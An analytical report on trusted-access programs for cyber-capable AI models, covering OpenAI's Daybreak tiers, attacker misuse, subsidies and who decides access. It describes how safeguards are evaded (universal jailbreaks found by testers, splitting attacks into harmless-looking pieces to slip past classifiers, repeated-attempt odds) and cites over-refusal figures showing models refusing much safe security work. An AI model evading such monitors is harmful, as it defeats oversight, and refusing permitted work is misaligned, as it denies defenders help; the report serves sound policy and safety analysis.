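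Five of the seven closed models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Astra refused the fewest safe requests of the five. It refused only five of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw, but all 157 requests for low-risk proofs of concept. Opus 5.5 also refused all 157, along with roughly half of the requests to explain a flaw, so it often wouldn't do basic code review.

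The line between safe and risky proofs of concept is uncertain, since pairs of experts agreed on which side one fell only 82.4% of the time. Still, it seems to reflect a real difference in how much a proof of concept helps an attacker. When researchers gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, proofs of concept from the most dangerous group, it produced full exploits in 26 of 27 cases, compared with 15 of 27 without them. In the least dangerous group, neither of the two models they tested produced a working exploit. Refusing to write proofs of concept from that group deprives defenders of some help and denies attackers very little.

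These findings support Saxe's complaint about the burden of restricting access, but they don't show that the restrictions should be removed. Of the closed models' refusals, 99.5% came from the provider's filters or a switch to a weaker model, rather than from the model itself. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue removes that layer for approved users. Users' explanations were also a poor guide to whether a request was safe. Telling Opus 5.5 that the work was a lab assignment cut its rate of help with safe requests from 53.4% to 37.0%. The same sentence cut the rate at which GPT-5.6 Terra, another closed model, refused risky requests from 54.5% to 20.8%. A claim typed into a prompt can therefore make a model less helpful to honest users and more helpful to dishonest ones, which is a reason to check users outside the conversation.

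Developers could also decide what to allow based on the request rather than on who is making it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes weighing how much an answer would contribute to an attack against how much it would help a defender and how often legitimate users need it. A developer using this approach could allow low-risk proofs of concept for everyone, without verifying users.

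### Do attackers avoid closed models?

Saxe's claim that attackers stay away from closed models is the easiest of his premises to check, and it has not held up well.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only cases with enough detail to study. The account holders knew, or should have known, that Anthropic was monitoring them. Two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware, and 80% had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

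Other attackers hide their identities. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers who register accounts automatically, cycle through free trials and buy anonymous access to premium models through middlemen. By November, thieves were breaking into companies' cloud accounts to use their AI services. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and underground shops resold the access, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

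Attackers who go to this much effort presumably get something from closed models that they can't easily get elsewhere, though it may only be convenience or the fact that stolen access is free. Their effort is still some evidence that open-weight models don't already give them everything they need.

None of this shows what share of attackers depend on closed models. Anthropic and Google can see abuse of their own services, but nobody can see criminals running open-weight models in private. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker of reported attacks, lists 289 cases since 2023, and the reports name a model in only 119. Saxe could still be right that most of the serious activity goes unobserved.

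### Have attackers gained little?

Saxe had decent support when he wrote that AI had mostly improved existing tactics, but the date of the evidence matters. In its February edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group described productivity gains in familiar activities such as reconnaissance and phishing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper from August, likewise describes documented misuse up to 2025 as mostly assistive. Anthropic's banned users mainly wanted help preparing for attacks, and only 54 of the 832 used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

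There were already signs of change. The same Anthropic study rated 33% of the account holders as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledged that better detection may explain part of that rise. In May Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed a criminal group had developed with AI, though probably not with Google's Gemini. The exploit let an intruder with a valid password skip the second login step on a widely used administration tool. The group planned to use it on a mass scale, and Google thinks it may have prevented this.

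The autumn evidence is harder to reconcile with Saxe's account. Google found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server, where Russian-speaking hackers had connected it to several frontier and local models. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, works out what the patch fixed, then writes and launches an exploit without a human operator. Otto (2026) noted in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that such tools are fast but leave noisy traces. In the tracker of reported incidents, AI carried out at least part of the attack itself in 13 of 80 cases in 2025, and in 79 of 177 in 2026 up to mid-November. The tracker counts published reports, so some of the increase will come from extra attention.

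Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. That is only one month, and the count doesn't separate out exploits that AI helped to write or measure breaches, which Saxe said to watch. Google's analysts stressed that the mechanics of intrusions had stayed the same, with many still relying on stolen passwords and unpatched systems. AI has also wasted defenders' time. After PHP, a language behind many websites, received two patches in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online, and defenders had to check them all.

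Saxe's claim that attackers had gained little was reasonable for 2025 but is now out of date, at least for speed and automation. His claim that there has been no crisis still holds, because none of these figures shows a surge in successful breaches.

### Replies to Saxe

Saxe's point that attackers already get in applies to skilled, well-funded teams. Broad release would matter more for other attackers. In Anthropic's data, an account holder's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of their risk score, and low- and mid-skill users were increasingly using Claude in live operations. In November the FBI warned that ARTEX, an open-source AI tool criminals had used since at least August, lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reproduced the warning.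 ARTEX supports Saxe in one respect, since limits on closed models did not keep the tool itself out of circulation. But it needs a model to drive it, and under his proposal the strongest ones would be available to anyone with an account.

Slow patching is a more serious problem. Saxe expects defenders to find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. But a system like exploit_agent turns each published fix into a way to attack everyone who hasn't installed it. The more flaws software makers fix with AI, the more of these attacks become possible, and hospitals and utilities will be the last to install the fixes. A Lawfare article defends the head start that managed access gives because discovery outpaces patching, but admits that managed access delays useful models for everybody.

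Saxe would answer that software makers can remove flaws before release, when there is no patch for attackers to study, but that does little about what he describes as a mountain of accumulated risk. Wide release also would not give every defender the strongest models. IAPS noted that Mythos cost roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so an operator with many systems to protect might not be able to afford it even if access were unrestricted.

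Saxe would keep monitoring as a safeguard, but it often works only after the damage is done. In Anthropic's highest-risk case, an espionage group used Claude Code as an attack platform and broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries before Anthropic disrupted the campaign in 2025. This year, a botnet with stolen credentials made millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before anyone revoked its access. A thief using a customer's account looks like the customer at first. Default restrictions limit how much help a thief can get from a stolen ordinary account. If every customer had full capability, every stolen account would be as useful to a criminal as a stolen Daybreak Red account is now.

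Anthropic seems to have drawn that conclusion from its own data, since the study lists real-time blocking and the verification program among the company's responses. There is still some benefit in having attackers use a monitored service. Anthropic could study those 832 accounts only because their owners had used its products, and an attacker who moves to a private open-weight model leaves no such record.

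### Where the three positions part

Releasing a model only to a small group shuts out nearly every defender for a while, and OpenAI's program puts stricter limits on unverified users. Saxe thinks the work of the people these restrictions affect would give defenders the advantage. He lists junior engineers, open-source enthusiasts, graduate students and hackers who attend the DEF CON conference, and he credits an earlier generation of academics with the basic work on fuzzing. The refusal studies strengthen his case, since they show unverified users being refused help even with work that is of almost no use to attackers.

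The parties also disagree about whether restricting access stops the attackers who matter. Saxe argues that attackers already have open-weight models. But some attackers steal and resell access to closed models, which suggests that those models are worth protecting, although trusted access protects them only as well as its restrictions and identity checks hold up.

Everyone in this dispute expects equal capability to become available without verification, and Saxe thinks it practically has. Tom Uren took the same view in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), after the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was speeding up attacks. But the lag between a closed model and its open equivalent may be the wrong thing to measure. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models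 the costs and benefits of holding a model back, separates that lag from the time each side needs to find a substitute. Restrictions help if attackers take longer than defenders to switch, and do harm if defenders take longer. The evidence so far doesn't establish how long either side takes. Hugging Face switched during an emergency, but it had its own machines and AI specialists. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that most users don't have the hardware to run a strong open-weight model. They can easily rent one, as Saebo and colleagues did by using a commercial service for all three of their open-weight models, but a criminal can do that as easily as a hospital, and without a compliance department's approval.

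## Who gets frontier cyber capability, and who decides

If a hospital uses OpenAI's models rather than a rented open-weight one, the help it gets depends on which group OpenAI puts it in. Ordinary users have not applied for anything. Verified individuals have passed an identity check and have Daybreak Blue. Approved organisations have Blue or Red, and a few selected partners inside Red also have GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's help page on Daybreak lists what each group gets and what it has to supply.

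| Group | Cyber help | What OpenAI asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | General models with default restrictions, for reviewing code, patching it and planning defences | Nothing extra |
| Verified individuals | Fewer refusals from some general models, for work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and sorting reported flaws | A paid plan, an identity check, a physical security key and stricter login rules |
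| Approved organisations | Blue: the same as verified individuals. Red: GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals from the newest general models, for writing exploits and carrying out authorised attacks | Details of the organisation, its security work and its intended uses. Red needs a separate approval and stronger verification |
| Selected partners | GPT-6 Cyber as well | A further approval, a verified security setup and the network addresses they will connect from |

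Blue access doesn't loosen the restrictions on OpenAI's strongest general models, which limits its value. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. With Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, they face the same default restrictions as the public, and only Red users get anything looser. OpenAI had planned in September to open advanced work with Astra to Blue users, and its help page says it is still working on that. kv.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* describes an OpenAI test in which models had to write working exploits for known flaws in programs such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Blue access refused all of them.

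The gap is much smaller for finding flaws. On a test with web applications whose source code the models could not see, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the planted flaws and Astra found 32%. Saebo and colleagues also found that Astra would explain nearly every flaw they asked about, without any verification. Trusted access therefore leaves much of flaw-finding open to everyone and moves exploitation to organisations.

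### What applicants have to supply

An individual must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Before OpenAI checks their identity, they must register at least two secure ways of signing in, including a physical security key. OpenAI then turns off passwords, login codes sent by text or email, and the usual ways of recovering an account. These rules make a verified account much harder to steal, but a user who loses both the sign-in devices and the recovery keys may never get back in. OpenAI gave people already in the program until 1 October to comply.

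Organisations seeking approval describe their security work and name the workspace they will use. Paying OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval. Reduced refusals are off by default, so after approval an owner has to turn them on for particular staff or projects. The organisation can test systems it owns or has explicit permission to test, but it can't resell the access, build it into a product or let its clients use it.

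OpenAI also wants to see some of what verified users do, which was a problem for customers who want it to keep none of their data. Approval for Daybreak still doesn't include Zero Data Retention. Since August, OpenAI has been introducing a compromise called Private Safety Processing, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes. OpenAI's older checks for these customers judged each request separately, while the new system looks for patterns across related requests, which can reveal an attack that no single request would. The customer's content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, and OpenAI planned a second version that would store it on OpenAI's servers under the customer's encryption keys. If the system detects a risk, OpenAI's staff learn what type of activity it found but can't read the conversation. The customer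 can check its own records and appeal.

By November, GPT-6 Cyber customers with Zero Data Retention had to have this system in place. A security firm that has promised its clients secrecy can now keep that promise and use OpenAI's strongest cyber model, provided it has the engineers to set the system up.

### How far access has spread

In mid-April 2026 OpenAI announced plans to give trusted access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Two days later it named 17 organisations that had signed up. Eight were banks or investment firms and the rest were technology and security companies. Five of them (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks), which include some of the best-defended companies in the world, were also launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In May, IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* reported that three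 of the five were using both companies' tools in parallel.

At the end of April, OpenAI opened the program to vetted government offices, from federal agencies down to local ones. Its most permissive models spread more slowly. In June, only about 30 partners had the finished version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to CyberMaterial. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported that by 3 September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak.

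That is quick growth for seven months, but there may be fewer than 2,000 organisations, because a company can have more than one workspace. If "thousands" means fewer than 10,000 people, the average is under five per organisation or workspace. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands would need the most advanced cyber tools, and 2,000 is at most about 1% of that. In a November TechCrunch story, *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz still gave the number of participants as "thousands" and pointed out that there are far more potential hackers.

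Governments have had the easiest access. On 10 September OpenAI announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US federal government. The agreement gives every verified federal, state, local and tribal government body approval for Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) says it runs from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. These bodies can also request Red, at full price. To get Blue, a county office therefore only needs to verify its identity, while other applicants have to persuade OpenAI that they are suitable.

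Outside the United States, OpenAI has supplied its cyber models to ENISA, NATO and the French, German and Polish agencies. OpenAI says Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure from persistent cyber attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute received GPT-5.4-Cyber in April to test the model and its safeguards, not to use it for defence.

### A billion dollars in subsidies

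OpenAI's first subsidy, in April, was $10 million in credits. The credits went first to four specialist security companies, Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, which was a sensible way to get software fixed quickly. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion.

The $1 billion covers subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for defenders who lack resources. OpenAI gave priority to water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It started in the United States and planned to add partner countries within weeks. A pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which gives threat warnings and incident support to thousands of American public bodies, combines the models with training and hands-on help. After earlier attacks on US water systems,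 OpenAI had offered affected states and utilities technical help and up to $1 million in free credits. By its account, their teams reviewed code and settings, wrote patches and checked that the patches worked without interrupting the water supply.

This subsidy is the part of the program aimed most directly at need, and it answers much of the complaint that OpenAI had no plan for organisations without security staff. Its success will depend on how recipients use it. OpenAI pays much of the billion in its own services, so the headline figure depends on the prices it sets. It also wants recipients to use up the money within six months, which makes sense if attackers are catching up but favours organisations that already have someone ready to run the model. Fernholz reported that OpenAI's search for exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, so a billion dollars would pay for more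 than 800 such searches. Small utilities will run short of people to check the results and install the fixes long before they use up their credits.

### Max Justicz and the Ubuntu flaw

Max Justicz is the chief technology officer of the startup Charge Robotics and follows security as a hobby. Some years ago he found a flaw in software that Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, relies on. In 2026 he joined Daybreak Blue, pointed GPT-5.6 Sol at the same code and asked it for bugs "as bad or worse." After two hours the model found a severe one that could have let an attacker take control of servers running Ubuntu. The Debian Project, which maintains the software, released a patch after Justicz reported the flaw. Nobody has found evidence that attackers used it.

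Justicz told Fernholz that he had spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and tokens. That covered several exploits, so this flaw cost him less.

A program that picked members by how many people depend on them would never have picked Justicz. His case is good evidence for verifying individuals, though he wasn't a beginner. He had found a flaw in the same code before, so he knew where to look and could recognise a real result. The case also shows how little the identity check establishes. Justicz said he had only uploaded a photo of his driver's licence, which a criminal with a valid licence could also have done.

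He also complained that OpenAI seemed to have recently "nerfed" Blue, making it less useful for finding vulnerabilities. This is one user's impression. According to OpenAI's help page, a Blue user who moves from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol goes back to the default restrictions. That could explain his complaint, since Blue would feel weaker to users who upgraded even if OpenAI had changed nothing on the older model.

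### The data rule for personal accounts

Individuals in the program had to turn on Advanced Account Security, a login protection that requires security keys. Doing so automatically switched off the setting that lets OpenAI train on their conversations. In late October OpenAI told them it would change how it used their data, but reports of the change conflict.

*OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI said that from 29 November it would use Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models and its safeguards against cyber misuse, "even when the 'improve the model for everyone' setting is off." Business and enterprise customers were exempt. Researchers reacted angrily, with good reason, because a Daybreak session may contain an unfixed flaw, often in a client's software, and a tester who has promised to keep it secret can't let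 it into a training set. OpenAI then sent a second email promising a separate way to opt out.

On 5 November, Fouad Matin of OpenAI clarified the policy in CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). He said that users could still opt out of having their Daybreak sessions used for training. He said the email was about safety, because Daybreak involves higher-risk activity and OpenAI wanted to be able to use the data to prevent abuse of its models. Reports such as Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026), which lead with training against the user's wishes, describe the first email accurately but not the later position. Under the later position, individuals can refuse training but not the use of their sessions for safety purposes.

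Cornelißen notes that users would have to find and turn on the new option, whereas the old arrangement protected them automatically. Matin's talk of "continuing" to opt out doesn't settle which default applies. The boundary between safety and training is also blurred, because one obvious way to improve a classifier is to train it on examples of risky requests. OpenAI wrote on its data controls page that it "may use content from your interactions" in Daybreak sessions to improve its model, which is closer to the email than to Matin's account.

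The same email announced that from 20 November individuals would no longer get reduced refusals when using the models through the API, though they could still use Blue in Codex. A researcher who had written software to scan many projects automatically would get the usual refusals unless they moved to a business account. The data rule doesn't apply to business accounts either, so both changes push serious independent researchers to register as businesses.

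### Who is left out

Independent researchers lose the most. They can't apply for Red, although OpenAI says a few individuals have access as an exception. Blue gives them no extra help with the newest models, and since November they have had weaker terms than a company of any size. OpenAI can defend the exclusion from Red, since an organisation has contracts, administrators and a reputation to protect, so it is easier to hold responsible than one person. But Justicz's discovery came from outside any security company, and it is hard to know how many similar discoveries the tighter rules will prevent.

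Open-source maintainers can apply for the subsidy, and Eric Wallace, an OpenAI researcher, told Fernholz that a "significant amount" of the company's computing power now goes to finding and patching flaws in open-source code for free. Fernholz was sceptical, because the Linux search cost much less than the roughly $6 million OpenAI spent on one mathematical problem. Wider access may also bring maintainers more reports than they can handle. In March HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for reporting flaws, paused its bounty for open-source software because AI-assisted researchers were finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026). Some reports described flaws that didn't exist, and maintainers had to read those too.

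Small firms can get approval, and a five-person consultancy can use Daybreak on a client's systems if the client agrees. Ordinary approval doesn't let it sell a product with Daybreak built in, which requires OpenAI's separate partner program. In September, OpenAI's partners announced more than 35 products and services built on its cyber models. Many small businesses will probably use the models through a larger company's product or service, which is better than nothing but leaves them dependent on that company's price.

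Defenders in countries that OpenAI's plans don't mention have the least prospect of access. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reported that the April action plan used the phrase "US and its allies." The plan's priorities included small operators such as hospitals, school districts and water utilities. The foreign government bodies OpenAI has since named all belong to Europe or NATO. Caution about state agencies is reasonable, because an agency that defends networks may also attack them, and OpenAI can't supervise it. A hospital in Kenya poses much less of that risk, but it may have to rely on an open-weight model to protect its own servers and settings.

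### Who decides

OpenAI still decides alone which private applicants get access, reviewing every request and setting its own criteria, although Sasha Baker said in April that it should not be the sole judge. When anyone else has a part in the decision, it is nearly always the US government.

Some of that influence comes through consultation. According to Gold, OpenAI held a workshop in Washington in April where officials from the White House, the Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon and its research agency, DARPA, tried the company's latest model. In the week of Baker's remarks, the national cyber director met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several large banks. In June, when OpenAI released the finished GPT-5.5-Cyber to about 30 partners, it stressed that it was still talking to the government about the model's capabilities and later releases. None of these accounts shows an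 official choosing or rejecting a particular customer.

The government's purchasing has had a more visible effect, because the September agreement admitted a whole class of users to Blue at once. The June presidential memorandum on strong models for national security staff also puts American officials among the first to get access. Both measures concern the government's own access, and neither gives a rejected researcher or a foreign hospital any claim to access.

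The government can also take access away, as it did over the summer with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Their relationship was already bad, as the Trump administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March after the company refused to give the US military unrestricted access to its models, Infosecurity Magazine reported. OpenAI has had an easier relationship with the government, but it is also American, so a similar order could interrupt Ukraine's or NATO's access to Daybreak. European agencies that build their defences on these models are accepting that risk.

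Government involvement makes decisions about access more accountable to American voters, who can remove a government that allocates access badly but have no comparable power over OpenAI. This answers part of Shevlane's worry about unaccountable companies, but not for defenders abroad, who can't remove either the US government or OpenAI.

### What would show that access follows need

OpenAI's published totals don't show whether access goes to the defenders who need it, because the totals combine all types of recipient. The 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces might be mostly water utilities or mostly banks. The recipients OpenAI has named are mainly large institutions, but they are a poor sample because companies like to advertise famous customers.

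There is also disagreement about what need means. Anthropic ranked its Glasswing partners by importance, measured by how many people depend on them. By that standard, a water utility serving 20,000 people never qualifies. Another standard is how badly a defender would cope without help, which puts the utility well ahead of JPMorgan Chase. OpenAI has used both. It applied the first when it gave priority to firms whose work protects millions, and the second when it designed the $1 billion subsidy.

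The most useful evidence would be the number of applications, approvals and refusals in each tier, and the time each decision took, broken down by the applicant's size, sector and country. If access follows need in the second sense, a hospital with one security employee and a bank with 500 should get the same answer after a similar wait when they supply the same proof. The comparison has to be between applicants with similarly secure accounts, because OpenAI might refuse a small operator out of caution rather than favouritism if a thief could easily take over its systems.

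The subsidy can be judged by how much each kind of recipient has used when the six months end in early March 2027, and how many fixes it has installed. A large unspent balance at the utilities would suggest that they were held back by a lack of staff rather than money or permission. The role of nationality will be clearer from whether OpenAI extends the subsidy beyond close US allies, and whether it explains how it chooses the "partner countries."

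The rollout of GPT-6 Cyber could provide evidence sooner. OpenAI has promised to extend the model to every Red customer and is working towards partnerships with security providers, infrastructure operators and national laboratories to test industrial systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). If OpenAI published the order in which it admitted customers, outsiders could compare that order with the size of each customer's contract.

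## Whether default restrictions and verification hold

Trusted access protects people only if the default restrictions withstand jailbreaks and verified users don't misuse the help they get. In 2026 developers also had to worry that a model with loosened safeguards would attack systems nobody had asked it to.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, suggests how much depends on the default restrictions. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted route in. GPT-6 Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research systems in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost per successful run of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

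The test conditions favoured the models. Nobody was defending the network, AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting point than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, which a customer can't do. OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra on general sale two weeks earlier, so its safeguards are most of the difference between the model a paying customer gets and the one AISI tested. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has tighter safeguards against high-risk cyber help.

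### The refusal figures

In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, about a fifth of the earlier rate. Given OpenAI's margin of error, Astra's failure rate could be between 5.6% and 11.6%.

The test used a fixed set of prompts written by other AI models, which OpenAI had instructed to get past its earlier models. Half came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, a sensible check that Astra had learned more than to recognise familiar attacks. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol still favours Astra, because OpenAI accepts that using prompts designed to beat the older models lowers their scores. The prompts were also not developed against Astra itself, as a real attacker's would be.

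A refusal rate can also be high because a model is overcautious. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model, refused 87.5% of the same kind of requests, compared with 79.8% for the stronger GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI says some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse more requests of all kinds, including legitimate ones.

The figure covers only what the model does by itself, without the classifiers and account checks that surround it in the product. It also counts single requests, and an attacker can make as many as they like. Suppose each attempt had the same chance of success, regardless of what had happened before. The chance of at least one success would then grow like this:

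| Attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 79% | 23% |
| 10 | over 99% | 59% |
| 30 | nearly 100% | 93% |

On these assumptions, Astra's training delays a persistent attacker but doesn't stop one. The real numbers will differ because attempts aren't independent. If Astra refuses some requests however the attacker words them, the table overstates the attacker's chances. If the attacker finds a jailbreak that works on every later request, the table understates them.

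Universal jailbreaks, which work across many different forbidden requests, matter more for serious attacks than occasional successes on single requests, because serious attacks take many steps. An attacker who needed 20 separate pieces of help, each with an 8.5% chance of getting through, would be refused most of the time. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker would have to find a way past the restrictions only once.

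OpenAI also ran a test that more closely resembles a persistent attack. Automated attackers held long conversations with the model and adjusted to its answers. The model passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of a given number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI rightly published the results as a curve over the number of attempts, but its 1 September announcement quoted only the 91.5%.

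### What the product adds to the model

In the product, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about a risky subject. If it is, a slower model classifies the request and can block the answer. For some higher-risk uses, another system monitors patterns in the model's internal activity and pauses an answer partway through for a further check. For users without trusted access, these layers also block some dual-use work that the model alone might do, such as searching for vulnerabilities on a large scale or chaining exploits together.

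OpenAI also monitors accounts over time. Repeated attempts at forbidden work can bring closer monitoring, stricter refusals, a suggestion to apply for trusted access, or a ban. The calculation in the table leaves out these consequences of failed attempts. If OpenAI closed an account after five suspicious requests, 30 attempts would take six accounts. Criminals can get more accounts, and Google has described attackers who register them automatically, but each one takes some effort or money.

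Filters have more trouble with an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI acknowledges in its threat model for Astra that a user can combine permitted steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into something harmful. It has expanded the context available to its monitors for high-risk users.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model and its safeguards together. Previously reported jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench. One part of the automated search for new jailbreaks, covering both cyber and biological risks, used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. The searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI says it added mitigations.

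Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get the model to give prohibited help, and OpenAI judged its severity partly by how much of its skill the model kept. The companies could see which safeguard had blocked them, which ordinary customers can't. Their result is encouraging, but OpenAI did find jailbreaks in its own search, where testers could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type.

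### What independent testers have found

The best public test of OpenAI's cyber safeguards was on an older model, GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted on its own. In OpenAI's later jailbreak test, GPT-5.5 refused 57% of requests. The two tests used different requests, and OpenAI's left out the product's other safeguards, but they show that a refusal rate is a poor measure of how well a model withstands an expert who keeps trying.

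OpenAI retests each new model against the jailbreaks that earlier testing found, so this jailbreak has probably stopped working, but new ones are harder to rule out. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology summarised two years of testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI had found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase.

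The hours of expert work needed to bypass the restrictions are a more useful measure than a refusal rate, because they can be compared with what an attacker stands to gain. Several hours is a real obstacle for a bored teenager but a small one for a criminal group that expects to earn millions. The time needed may have grown considerably since 2025, and Astra's training was meant to lengthen it. OpenAI's safety report does not give the number of hours for Astra.

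Anthropic's default restrictions have failed at least one outside test, in which Amazon researchers found a disputed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 can expose some of what Anthropic reserves for verified users.

AISI tested Astra before its release, but OpenAI lists those tests under the model's conduct and how easily people can monitor it. OpenAI doesn't name AISI or its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as a tester in its account of Astra's cyber safeguards. The claim that strangers can't easily reach Astra's Critical capability therefore rests on OpenAI's own tests and its summary of the four private companies' work.

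An independent team could settle much of this by attacking the product as customers get it, with the classifiers running and OpenAI free to ban the testers' accounts. The team would have a fixed budget and would report how long it took to get a working exploit for an unknown flaw, or that it failed to get one. It would have to repeat the test for each major release, since the 91.5% figure is for GPT-6 Astra and may not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra.

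### What an identity check shows

An identity check puts a name on an account but doesn't establish what its owner intends, as Justicz's licence photo illustrated. The name helps OpenAI ban a person permanently or answer police questions. But many people who later misuse access would pass the check honestly, including an employee who falls out with an employer or a consultant who looks through a former client's systems.

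An approved organisation chooses which of its staff get the looser settings, so OpenAI relies on the customer's hiring, supervision and offboarding. Kale (2026) argued in *The waitlist is not the control* that a company isn't shown to be ready to use such a model safely just because a vendor admitted it.

The check also can't show who will be using the account later. The security keys that OpenAI requires resist phishing, but they do less against an intruder who already controls the user's computer, and nothing to stop a user from lending or selling the account. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires by default that requests from customers' own software come from approved networks, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. A thief would therefore usually need access to the customer's network as well as the stolen credentials.

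A stolen account or an impostor in the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, is a greater risk than one would expect from the tier's 2% completion rate for advanced exploit requests. In another set of tests, OpenAI found that Blue raised the share of proof-of-concept exploits GPT-5.6 Sol completed from 5% to 90%, and the share of red-teaming tasks from 8% to 66%. The results for Astra with Blue were similar, though by November OpenAI had not yet opened that combination to ordinary Blue users. The higher completion rates also help defenders, who need proofs of concept to decide what to fix first.

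The top tier offers even more. Rob Lee of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, said his team tested one of OpenAI's models on a mock power plant and told it "almost nothing." The model found two zero-days in software that engineers use to manage the plant's protective equipment, Help Net Security reported. An approved customer who wanted to attack a power plant would have the same model. OpenAI has added limits on requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure, and it tested its protections with Dragos in a lab.

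OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes "compromised trusted identities" and use outside an approved scope. Its safety report describes how it escalates suspicious accounts, but not how many verified accounts it has suspended or found in the wrong hands. From that report, an outsider can't tell whether the program has had no abuse or whether OpenAI has missed abuse or kept it private.

The cloud-account thefts that Google reported involved ordinary paid access. They show that there is a market for stolen access, and access to a model that rarely refuses would presumably sell for more. But Daybreak accounts have stronger login protection, so the theft rate for ordinary accounts is a poor guide to how often Daybreak accounts would be stolen.

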